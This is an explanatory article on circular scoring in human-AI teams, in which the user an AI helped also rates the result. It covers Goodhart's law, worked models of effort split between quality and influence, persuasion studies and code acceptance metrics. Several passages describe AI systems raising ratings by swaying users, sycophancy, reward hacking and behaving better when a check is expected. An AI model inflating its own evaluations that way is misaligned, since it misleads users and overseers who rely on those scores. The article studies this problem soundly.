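# Circular scoring in human-AI teams: when the person the AI helps also grades the result

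## How human-AI teams are scored, and when a score is circular

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work together on something, such as a program, a diagnosis or an essay. People who build, buy or study these systems need to know how good the resulting work is. The easiest way to find out is to ask the person who worked with the AI, but the AI may have influenced that person's judgment as well as the work.

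Suppose a programmer spends an hour with a coding assistant working on a faulty payment form, then accepts the assistant's code, gives the session five stars and reports having saved an hour. A manager would see three good results, all from one person whom the assistant has just spent an hour advising on where the fault lay, why the repair was sound and what was safe to ignore. If the repair is wrong but the explanation is convincing, the results will be the same. Their agreement doesn't make them more reliable, because a single mistaken belief is enough to produce all three.

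### Testing the team instead of the AI alone

Most AI benchmarks test a model working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, called for more *centaur evaluations*, which score a human and an AI on a task they solve together. According to the project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, such a test must specify the human (who takes part, and with what training), the interface (what the person and model can see and do) and the scoring rule. The page compares models using a production function from economics, Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget, L is the minutes of human time and Y is the pair's performance. Setting L to zero gives the AI's performance alone, and setting K to zero gives the human's. The uplift is the pair's gain over either one alone.

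Advocates give several reasons for evaluating teams despite the extra work. Exam-style benchmarks stop separating models once the models become very good at exams. Tests without people are poor at measuring whether an explanation helps somebody check an answer. Benchmarks also steer development, so a field that rewards imitation of people will tend to build replacements for them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue this last point most strongly in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They expect team evaluation to reward abilities that solo benchmarks neglect, such as asking a good clarifying question or expressing uncertainty. They also cite findings by Bansal and co-authors that a team can do worse with the most accurate AI, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

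This is a good case for testing the pair, but it leaves open who marks the result. The production function depends on how Y is measured, and the definition of a centaur evaluation requires an explicit scoring rule but doesn't specify who applies it. The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose include both the accuracy of the result and the user's satisfaction and sense of control. These two kinds of measure are easily mixed, as in their sketch of a first study, where participants would work on real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. The researchers would record how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and how often they are correct to do so. The count of acceptances comes from the participant, but somebody or something else has to establish whether each acceptance was correct.

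### Who can grade the joint output

The user can supply three kinds of score. An *acceptance rate* is the share of the AI's shown suggestions that the user accepts. A code editor can log it without asking the user anything. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a worked example of training a code-completion model, counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the programmer makes some other edit. A *user rating* is an explicit verdict, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. A *self-report* is the user's own estimate of how sure they are, how well they did or how much the AI helped, such as the programmer's estimate that it saved an hour.

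The alternatives are ground truth and external graders. *Ground truth* is a standard of correctness set independently of the team's interaction, such as a known answer or a measured outcome. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used it to score 45 programmers, each of whom did two coding tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Participants could run some tests as they worked, but a separate set of hidden tests determined whether they passed. People passed 18.89% of tasks alone and 31.11% with Copilot. Copilot without a human, running a 2025 model, passed 0.67%, largely because the researchers kept only task templates that AI nearly always failed. They also asked participants about their confidence and their trust in the AI, but did not count those answers in the pass rate.

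An *external grader* is a person or model that scores a team's joint output but didn't help make it. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), human reviewers compared research proposals by human-AI pairs with proposals by pairs of humans, and found no significant gain in overall quality from the AI.

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, match the grader to the task: tests for code, experts for medical advice, users for a service meant to meet the user's goal, and a language model with a written rubric for open-ended work. They used the rubric for their own four tasks, which included travel plans and charts. They kept user ratings out of the quality measure, partly to avoid "circularity", by which they meant a statistical problem where the same survey defines quality and then tests whether users perceive it. Users' ratings of the outcome correlated with the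 rubric scores at only 0.14, and users' confidence in their charts did not correlate with the rubric scores at all. These low correlations do not prove that the AI swayed anyone, since users may have cared about things the rubric left out, and the chart sample was only 42 sessions. Still, an evaluator who replaces one kind of score with the other should expect the sessions to rank differently.

In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals working with Anthropic's Claude on problems from their own jobs and asked them to rate the output from 1 to 5. The professionals gave a 5 in 53.5% of sessions and a 4 in another 31.0%. Hayati and colleagues call such ratings "the ground truth for whether human-agent collaboration works". The ratings have some value, since an architect knows better than a stranger what a floor plan is for. But the architect has also just spent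 an hour or more with Claude, so a 5 could mean that the plan is good or only that the conversation made it look good.

### Three conditions for a circular score

A score is circular when it meets three conditions:

1. the scorer took part in the work;
2. the AI can change the score while the true quality of the output stays fixed; and
3. nothing from outside the interaction enters the score.

True quality, or Q, is how good the joint output is by the standard the evaluation exists to serve. All three conditions are necessary. If the scorer took no part in the work, the problem is the more familiar one of an impressionable outside judge. If the AI cannot influence the score, self-scoring does no harm of this kind, as when a user only copies down the reading on a thermometer. If outside information enters, a fact that the AI did not supply could contradict the user.

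An AI can affect a circular score in two ways. It can improve the output, which the person then scores higher because it is better. It can also change what the person believes about the output, what they expected of it, or which faults they think to look for, so that the score rises though the output is no better. The part of the score due to this second effect is the influence on the judge, or I. Leaving noise aside, the score is roughly Q plus I. Simple addition is an idealisation, but it is enough to show the difficulty.

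Suppose that users give version A of an assistant 4.2 stars on average and version B 4.5. Version B may write better code, the same code with a more reassuring explanation, or slightly worse code with a much more reassuring one. Assigning users to the versions at random shows that the change of version caused the extra 0.3 stars, but not which of these differences was responsible. A larger trial would not resolve this either, because adding users reduces the noise but does not change I.

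Besides praising the finished work, the AI can influence the person's grade earlier, by suggesting how to do the work. In the study by Luo and colleagues, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, such as a new core algorithm. That may well have been a good choice, and the hidden tests could check whether it was. But a programmer who adopts the AI's approach probably also picks up some idea of what a good solution looks like, and then judges the result by that idea.

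Some scores are more circular than others. When a programmer rates an assistant's help with a payment form as soon as the session ends, the rating reflects almost no evidence from outside the interaction. The same programmer's rating a month later is less circular, because by then customers have used the form. Running tests before approving the code also adds some outside evidence, unless the assistant wrote the tests.

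Adding an outsider to the scoring does not always add independent information. In *Kolab*, two labellers watched the recordings and marked whether each professional adopted (65.9%), modified (19.1%) or rejected (15.0%) the AI's contributions. The labellers took no part in the work, but even perfect labels would only record the professionals' own decisions. Similarly, a model trained to predict users' ratings reproduces any influence the AI had on those ratings, and does so more faithfully as its predictions improve.

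### Hard cases

Suppose a user approves code that later passes hidden tests. The approval is still circular, because the tests played no part in it. Circularity depends on how a score is produced, so a circular score can be correct. The test result is a separate score and is not circular. An evaluator who counts only approvals of code that passes the tests is using a new measure that includes outside information.

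*A customer rates a support agent who used AI.* The team here is the agent and the AI. The customer described the problem but did not write the replies, so the condition that the scorer took part is mostly not met. The AI can still influence the rating, because warmer apologies may raise satisfaction without solving more problems. If the survey is sent after the refund should have arrived, rather than as the chat closes, the customer can take into account whether it did. If the customer talks to the AI directly, with no agent, the customer becomes the user and the rating becomes circular.

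*A colleague grades the work after reading the AI's own explanation of it.* The colleague is an external grader, so the score is not circular by this definition. But the AI can still influence the grader through its explanation, and a persuasive one can raise the grade of mediocre work. This matters in software, where the assistant that wrote a proposed change may also write the summary attached to it. The colleague's own knowledge gives some protection, and grading the code before reading the summary gives more.

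When a writer rates a poem they wrote without AI, the rating is ordinary self-assessment, even if it is biased. If they wrote it with an AI, whether the rating is circular depends on the standard the poem is meant to meet. A magazine editor choosing poems has a standard separate from the writer's, so the writer's rating is circular when used to measure how well the poem meets the editor's standard. If the poem is for the writer's own pleasure, the writer's taste is the standard, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the rating to change while the quality stayed the same.

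### Automation bias, sycophancy and annotator feedback

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. This error in the person's decision lowers the quality of the work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring them to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. The researchers could detect this only because they had a way of telling which suggestions were incorrect, so their measurement was not circular even though the participants were biased.

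Circular scoring is a measurement fault that can occur without automation bias. For example, a careful user may catch every error and still rate the assistant too highly because it is charming. The two do the most damage together. A programmer who trusts a bad fix lets the bug into the code and, for the same reason, doesn't lower the assistant's rating.

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is one way to influence the judge, but a fluent explanation or tidy formatting can raise a rating without any flattery. Sycophancy can also spoil the work, and if an external grader then marks that work down, the score is sound even though the model was sycophantic.

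Annotators are paid by developers to judge AI outputs for training, and don't use the AI for a task of their own. A persuasive answer can mislead them too, but they come to the output without having taken part in the conversation that produced it. Users have spent time in that conversation, chosen some of its steps, and may want it to have gone well. They also know far more about what they needed. Findings about annotators therefore do not automatically apply to users, or vice versa.

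### Reporting a score, choosing by it and training on it

How much harm a circular score does depends on how people use it. Reporting it does the least harm. Anthropic offers organisations a dashboard for Claude Code, its coding assistant, that shows lines of code accepted and the rate at which users accept suggestions. Claude Code also prompts users to rate how Claude is doing in the session, and according to Anthropic the prompt records only the rating, with no transcript. This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from later checking the rating against the work. Readers may be misled by such figures, but reporting alone does not push the AI towards more influence.

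The pressure rises when a developer uses the score to choose between systems. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) presents PULSE, a method for comparing designs of software agents by user satisfaction. PULSE includes a model that predicts satisfaction from features of the user, the agent and the state of the task, which narrows the confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average compared with a standard A/B test. The result is a more precise estimate of satisfaction, but satisfaction still combines the quality of the work (Q) with the agent's influence on the user (I). When two designs produce equally good work, the one with more influence over its users scores higher and is chosen. This effect is limited because a developer can only choose among existing designs.

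Training on the score removes that ceiling. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. If its benchmarks show no significant regression, it releases the next version, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of one model, the share of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Persistence is a less circular measure than a click, since failing builds and colleagues' reviews can remove a bad edit. RLinf uses the click itself, rewarding the model when the user presses Tab, with no other model in between. A behaviour that raises I earns the same reward as one that raises Q, so training will reinforce either without anyone having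 intended it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people need to know that a signal taken from interaction logs measures what they think it does before optimising against it. They do not see this as an obstacle to their programme, because strong benchmarks of team performance would create their own incentive to improve teams, by training or by other means. This argument holds only if the AI has not been advising whoever grades the benchmarks.

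## Four ways an optimised score fails when the AI can influence the judge

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. Most people know the law from a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits that wording to the anthropologist Strathern and thinks the social scientist Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell was concerned with people who distort a measure because decisions depend on it, while Goodhart was concerned with relationships that fail when the rules change.

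A score that comes from the AI's own user can fail in both of these ways, and in others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used in its place. Optimisation here means anything that favours higher scores, from picking the best-rated assistant on a list to training a model on the ratings.

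With ordinary rating noise, E, added to true quality, Q, and influence on the judge, I, the full score is

S = Q + I + E

The noise comes from such things as a user's bad mood or an unusually easy task.

### The four forms

The *regressional* form comes from selection alone. Anyone who picks the highest value of an imperfect measure also tends to pick a high value of its error. If a company tries ten assistants and keeps the one with the best average rating, that assistant is probably good, but its users were probably also generous. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the simplest and the only unavoidable one, since every measure is inexact.

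In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The relationship may always have been more complicated than it looked, or it may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built to measure. A user's approval is also reliable only within a certain range. When a coding assistant proposes a twenty-line change, a programmer can read it, and approval is decent evidence that it works. When the change is two thousand lines long, the programmer skims it, and approval depends mostly on the assistant's summary.

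The *causal* form requires an intervention. Suppose well-rated sessions tend to contain long explanations, because an assistant that has found the real fault has more to say about it. The developer notices the correlation and instructs the assistant to explain everything at length. The explanations get longer, but the assistant is no better at finding faults. The most direct version is to change the measure itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. Making five stars the default in the rating box is similar.

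The *adversarial* form involves a second party whose goals differ from the evaluator's. That party may act on its own initiative, knowing how the evaluator will choose, or the evaluator may create the problem by offering a reward. In one story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. Training an assistant on its users' ratings is like offering that bounty, because the assistant can earn high ratings either by doing good work or by influencing the users.

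### Choosing the best-rated assistant

Suppose quality varies between assistants with a variance of 1, a single rating adds noise with a variance of 1, and no assistant influences its users. Quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If assistant A scores one point higher than assistant B, how much better should the evaluator expect A to be?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a case like this. The expected lead in quality is the lead in score multiplied by

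Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

With both variances at 1, A's expected lead is half a point, and the rest of its observed lead is luck. If the evaluator averages 100 independent ratings of each assistant, the noise variance falls to 0.01 and the expected lead rises to 1/1.01, or 0.99 points.

Now let each assistant have a fixed level of influence over its users, unrelated to its quality, with a variance of 2 across assistants. For an average of n ratings, the multiplier becomes

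Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(I) + Var(E)/n)

| Expected lead in quality for a one-point lead in score | One rating | Average of 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Influence with variance 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A million ratings would still give only 0.33, because averaging removes the noise but not the influence that all of an assistant's users share.

Choosing by score still helps here. If the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of ten assistants, each with 100 ratings, the winner will on average be 0.89 points better than a typical assistant, compared with 1.53 if the assistants had no influence on the evaluator. But its score will be 2.67 points above average, three times its real advantage.

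*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" This means discounting the score by the right multiplier. An evaluator can do this for noise by estimating it from how much raters of the same assistant disagree. Influence is harder to discount because both it and quality are stable traits of the assistant, so the evaluator cannot tell from the ratings alone how much of the variation comes from each. The evaluator needs an outside measure of quality for at least some of the work.

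The calculation also assumes that influence and quality are unrelated. A lead in score is worth more than 0.33 if better assistants tend to be more convincing, and less if they tend to be less convincing. With these variances, a correlation between influence and quality below about −0.71 would make the higher-rated assistant worse on average.

The normal distribution also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme values are more common in the error. Choosing higher scores remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but further selection becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison. If most assistants sway their users slightly and a few sway them enormously, those few could get the highest scores regardless of their quality.

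### Optimising against the judge

Suppose now that an assistant in training can divide its effort between quality, x, and influence, y. Neither can be negative, and the budget is x² + y² = 1. Quality is Q = ax and influence is I = by, both starting from zero. Leaving out noise, the score is

S = ax + by

For a fixed budget, this sum is largest when x and y are in the same proportion as a and b. That gives

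x = a/√(a² + b²) and y = b/√(a² + b²)

and therefore

S = √(a² + b²) and Q = a²/√(a² + b²)

Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that effort spent on influence raises the score twice as fast as effort spent on quality. The assistant then puts 0.45 into quality and 0.89 into influence. The score rises by √5, or 2.24, of which only 0.45 is quality. If the assistant could not influence the grader, it would put all its effort into quality, which would rise by 1.0. Having the user grade the result therefore more than doubles the gain in score and cuts the gain in quality by more than half.

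In this version the work still improves, but by less than it could have. Influence can also damage the work, for example if the assistant reassures users by leaving out warnings they need. Let Q = x − y and I = 3y. The score is then x − y + 3y = x + 2y, as before, so the assistant makes the same choice and the score again rises by 2.24. But quality now changes by 0.45 − 0.89, a fall of about 0.45. An evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell these two cases apart.

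Wang and Huang (2026) prove a more general result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their model has any number of aspects of quality, diminishing returns to effort on each, and an evaluation that covers only some of them. A system optimised under that evaluation puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation omits, so the result is worse than the same effort could have produced. They treat sycophancy as a case where the evaluation gives too much weight to users' satisfaction compared with accuracy. Their theorem shows that quality falls short of the best achievable result, like the gap between 0.45 and 1.0, but does not imply that quality falls below where it started.

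Wang and Huang also allow for a system that follows the score only partly and otherwise follows the designer's real aim. With an equal mix, the assistant in the first example maximises x + y instead of x + 2y. Quality rises by 0.71 instead of 0.45, and the score by 2.12 instead of 2.24. The gain in quality is over 50% larger, while the gain in score is only about 5% smaller, because the score is nearly flat around its peak. In this model, at least, the last increases in score lose the most quality relative to their size.

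The numbers for a and b are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes constant returns to influence, though real users may grow suspicious of an assistant that is always reassuring. It also assumes that quality and influence compete, though a clear explanation can help a programmer find a bug and also make the assistant look good. Finally, it leaves out that training can make the assistant more capable, which would increase a, and that training may stop well before the score reaches its maximum.

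### Telling the forms apart

Suppose an assistant's explanations have become longer and its ratings have gone up. Which form of Goodhart's law is at work, if any, depends on how the explanations became longer. Length alone is not enough to tell, and Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate both the extremal and the causal forms.

| How the explanations got longer | Form | What to check |
|---|---|---|
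| The company picked the best-rated of several assistants, which happened to write more | Regressional | Collect fresh ratings. A lead due to noise will shrink. A lead due to influence will not, so have an outside grader score the work too |
| Longer explanations used to help, but they are now longer than users can check | Extremal | Have an outside grader score work at each length, and look for the point where ratings and quality part ways |
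| The developer saw that good sessions had long explanations and told the assistant to write more | Causal | Keep the work the same and assign explanation length at random. Any rise in ratings for the same work is influence |
| Training rewarded high ratings, and the explanations grew without anyone asking for it | Adversarial, in the broad sense | Compare versions from before and after training, using both users and an outside grader |

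More than one row can apply to the same failure. For example, training might lengthen explanations until users stop checking them. The cause would then be adversarial and the mechanism extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant expect this overlap, since they describe the adversarial form as working through the other three.

How quality changes over time is another clue. If the score's only flaw is normally distributed noise, expected quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues trained models against an imperfect scorer and found that quality, as judged by a larger model standing in for people, first rose and then fell. They concluded that simple noise alone could not explain this, and attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form.

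The remedy depends on the type of failure. More raters will help with noise, a limit on length may fix an extremal problem, and a developer can withdraw an instruction that turned out to be a mistake. If training produced the change, a limit on length may only move the influence elsewhere, such as into a more confident tone, unless the developer also changes what training rewards.

### Is "regressional" Goodhart, and does "adversarial" need an agent?

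An online essay, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the regressional form is not really an example of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest person won't be the best player. But if taller players are still better on average, using height to choose players hasn't made it a worse measure. The essay would apply the law only to failures beyond this unavoidable error.

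The objection partly applies to the selection example above. A one-point lead in rating predicts a 0.33-point lead in quality whether the assistants are near the top of the list or the middle, so the rating was already a poor measure before selection. The essay does concede that correlation usually falls within a group chosen for its high scores, which is closer to the collapse Manheim and Garrabrant describe. An evaluator has to correct for the error whatever it is called.

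The second dispute matters more for AI. Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial form as one involving an agent with different goals. Gao and colleagues describe it as a model actively manipulating the measure, and did not think the models in their 2022 experiments could do that. By their description, an assistant that only learned a reassuring manner from training on ratings would not count. The cobra story suggests a looser definition, in which a reward only has to change behaviour in a way the evaluator didn't intend.

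The essay criticises the category for being too broad and for being defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics, though its author had largely come to accept the second point. In a reply beneath the essay, Manheim noted that the 2018 paper had called for more work on the adversarial form. Manheim also pointed to a later argument that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

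The looser reading, which doesn't require the assistant to have goals of its own, is enough to explain an inflated team rating. Whether the assistant has such goals matters when the evaluator runs a spot check. A reassuring manner learned in training will probably show up there too, but a system pursuing its own goal might behave better when it expects a check. Wang and Huang conjecture that systems above some level of capability will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. When the user is the judge, this may not take much capability, because an ordinary explanation can change the user's mind.

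### How large can the influence be?

Both worked examples assumed that the AI could strongly influence the judge. Experiments on political opinion provide some of the best evidence on how far a conversation with an AI can change someone's mind.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems instructed to persuade moved opinion about 13 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. When people were given a £1 bonus that they could donate to charity, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7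 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to mark an assistant down for a bad explanation.

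Those participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this covert persuasion had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open one.

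This is largely because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about twice as large, so a passing remark also appears to be much weaker than a sustained argument. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

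That reaction limits how much influence an assistant can exert before its ratings fall, but it may not limit subtler influence. Velez and colleagues also scored replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. A developer who trained on such scores would favour influence that users are less likely to notice.

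Findings about political opinions may not carry over to judgments of work, because some work, such as code, can be checked against a right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They used quiz questions with known answers and paid people for getting them right. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, argued for the correct answer, and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. So a persuasive AI can shift judgments of fact even when mistakes cost the judge money.

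The AI's influence can also make the user's judgments more accurate. If an assistant persuades a doubtful programmer that a correct fix works, the programmer's rating moves closer to the truth. The simple model would need another term for the user's own bias to cover this case.

People taking the quiz became less likely to follow Claude's advice as the questions went on, though the decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Users who work with an assistant for months may likewise learn when to distrust it, provided they find out about its mistakes. They may also know the subject far better than a quiz taker does, and most assistants aren't instructed to persuade anyone. For these reasons, an assistant's influence on the rating of a piece of work could be much smaller than 21 points on a political question, although points of political support can't be converted into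 stars.

Other differences point the opposite way. Velez and colleagues' main obstacle was a shortage of openings, which disappears when the user comes to the assistant to discuss the work they will later rate. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot covertly instructed to favour social media. Attitudes moved about five times as much as they did on basic income.

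Also, people usually give their rating as the session ends, before the AI's influence on them has begun to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

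## Acceptance rates and other traces of what users keep

Programmers who work with AI judge it without filling in a rating. They accept or reject each suggestion, often within seconds, and the editor can log the choice. If they later delete the code, rewrite it or complain about it, the company can log that too. These traces take no extra effort from users and cover people who would never answer a survey. They differ in how long the user has had to find out that the AI was wrong.

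### What the editor logs

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, described the logging behind GitHub Copilot when it was still mainly a code-completion tool. The software counted an opportunity whenever a completion might help, then noted whether it showed one and whether the programmer accepted it. It looked again after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds to see whether the accepted text was still there. "Mostly unchanged" meant that the text differed by less than 33% on a standard measure of edits. The 2,047 users in the study had these averages over about four weeks:

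| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Opportunities | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

The acceptance rate here is 27%. *Persistence* measures whether accepted code is still there later. After ten minutes, 48% of accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged.

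Neither figure cleanly measures how good the suggestions are. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it, and that they reject others by accident. Programmers may also edit a suggestion that they found useful. Ziegler and colleagues note that a rough suggestion can be a useful template, worth more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes.

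Agents that write whole changes need different measures. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two that Cursor uses. Its "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. A user who pastes in an error report is probably unhappy, while Heule and Katz consider moving on to the next feature strong evidence that the agent did its job. But users will also move on if they wrongly believe the feature works.

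### How acceptance became a standard measure

Acceptance rates became popular partly because the alternatives were poor. A researcher can delete a method name from a program and check whether a tool restores it, but a ten-line completion may have many acceptable forms. Companies therefore counted the suggestions users accepted, assuming that a tool helped more if it contributed more code. Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub studied whether these counts reflected how productive users felt.

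Researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the answers into one score and compared it with dozens of logged measures. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation, at 0.24. The correlation was only 0.06 for the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds, and 0.00 for the share unchanged after ten minutes.

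A correlation of 0.24 leaves about 94% of the variation in perceived productivity unexplained. The contrast with persistence is also weaker than it looks, because the share of shown suggestions that remained unchanged correlated with perceived productivity at 0.21 after 30 seconds and 0.17 after ten minutes. Whether accepted code lasted had almost no connection with perceived productivity.

Even a much higher correlation would not have shown that acceptance tracks quality, because the same person supplied both numbers. Suppose that acceptance and the survey answer each equal Q + I plus separate noise with variance Var(E). Their correlation is then

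Var(Q + I) / (Var(Q + I) + Var(E))

If Var(Q + I) is 1 and Var(E) is 3.17, the correlation is 0.24, whether users differ only in the quality of the help they received or only in how much the AI has impressed them. Telling these cases apart would require an outside measurement.

Ziegler and colleagues warned that perceived productivity may not be actual productivity, and cited a small experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished no faster. They also noted that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions will probably not be especially productive. Even so, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate. It later decided that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well.

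Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool and when. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, people accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their usual hours. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. A randomised test of two versions balances such habits across the groups, but a comparison of two departments doesn't.

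### RealHumanEval

Mozannar and colleagues had the outside measurement. They gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Participants worked without AI or with one of seven models, as autocomplete or chat, and hidden tests determined whether each solution counted. Three of the models gave autocomplete suggestions:

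| Model | Suggestions accepted | Rated helpfulness (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

The times combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model. The models rank in the same order by acceptance rate as by rated helpfulness, but in a different order by time saved. An evaluator who saw only the first two columns would have preferred CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b, although people took longer with the smaller model. Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions often ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, and that its chat version was slow.

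The reversal involves only two models and about 30 people per condition, and neither the difference in acceptance between the models nor CodeLlama-34b's time saving was statistically significant. It is an example of how users can prefer one model but perform better with another, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

Persistence matched the time savings better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. The apparent conflict with Ziegler and colleagues may arise because they compared persistence with users' impressions, while Mozannar and colleagues compared it with measured time. Persistence could easily be worse than acceptance at predicting impressions and better at predicting time. CodeLlama-34b's suggestions may also have persisted because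 people accepted so few of them, and only the obviously good ones.

### Acceptance, defects and time since 2025

Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on small pieces of code. Newer research follows AI contributions into code review and beyond. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared suggestions that people and AI agents made while reviewing other people's changes. Programmers adopted 53.7% of human suggestions about defects and 16.7% of the agents' suggestions. But humans made only 616 such suggestions and the agents made 33,019, so programmers adopted about 330 from humans and 5,500 from agents. We can't tell from adoption alone whether the agents fixed far more defects or buried a few useful warnings under thousands of useless ones.

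Acceptance rates can miss a suggestion's effects on people other than the one who accepts it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials of a tool that drafts a fix when a reviewer comments on a code change. The person who wrote the change decides whether to accept the fix. Showing the drafts to reviewers as well substantially slowed the review, and the acceptance rate does not measure that delay.

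Some problems appear long after users accept the AI's work. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) examined how software projects changed after adopting Cursor, partly because earlier work, which found that maintainers merged 83.8% of one agent's changes, had not followed the projects over time. According to the summary by Xia and Miller (2026) in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, development in the 807 projects sped up temporarily, but code complexity and automated warnings rose persistently and eventually slowed the work.

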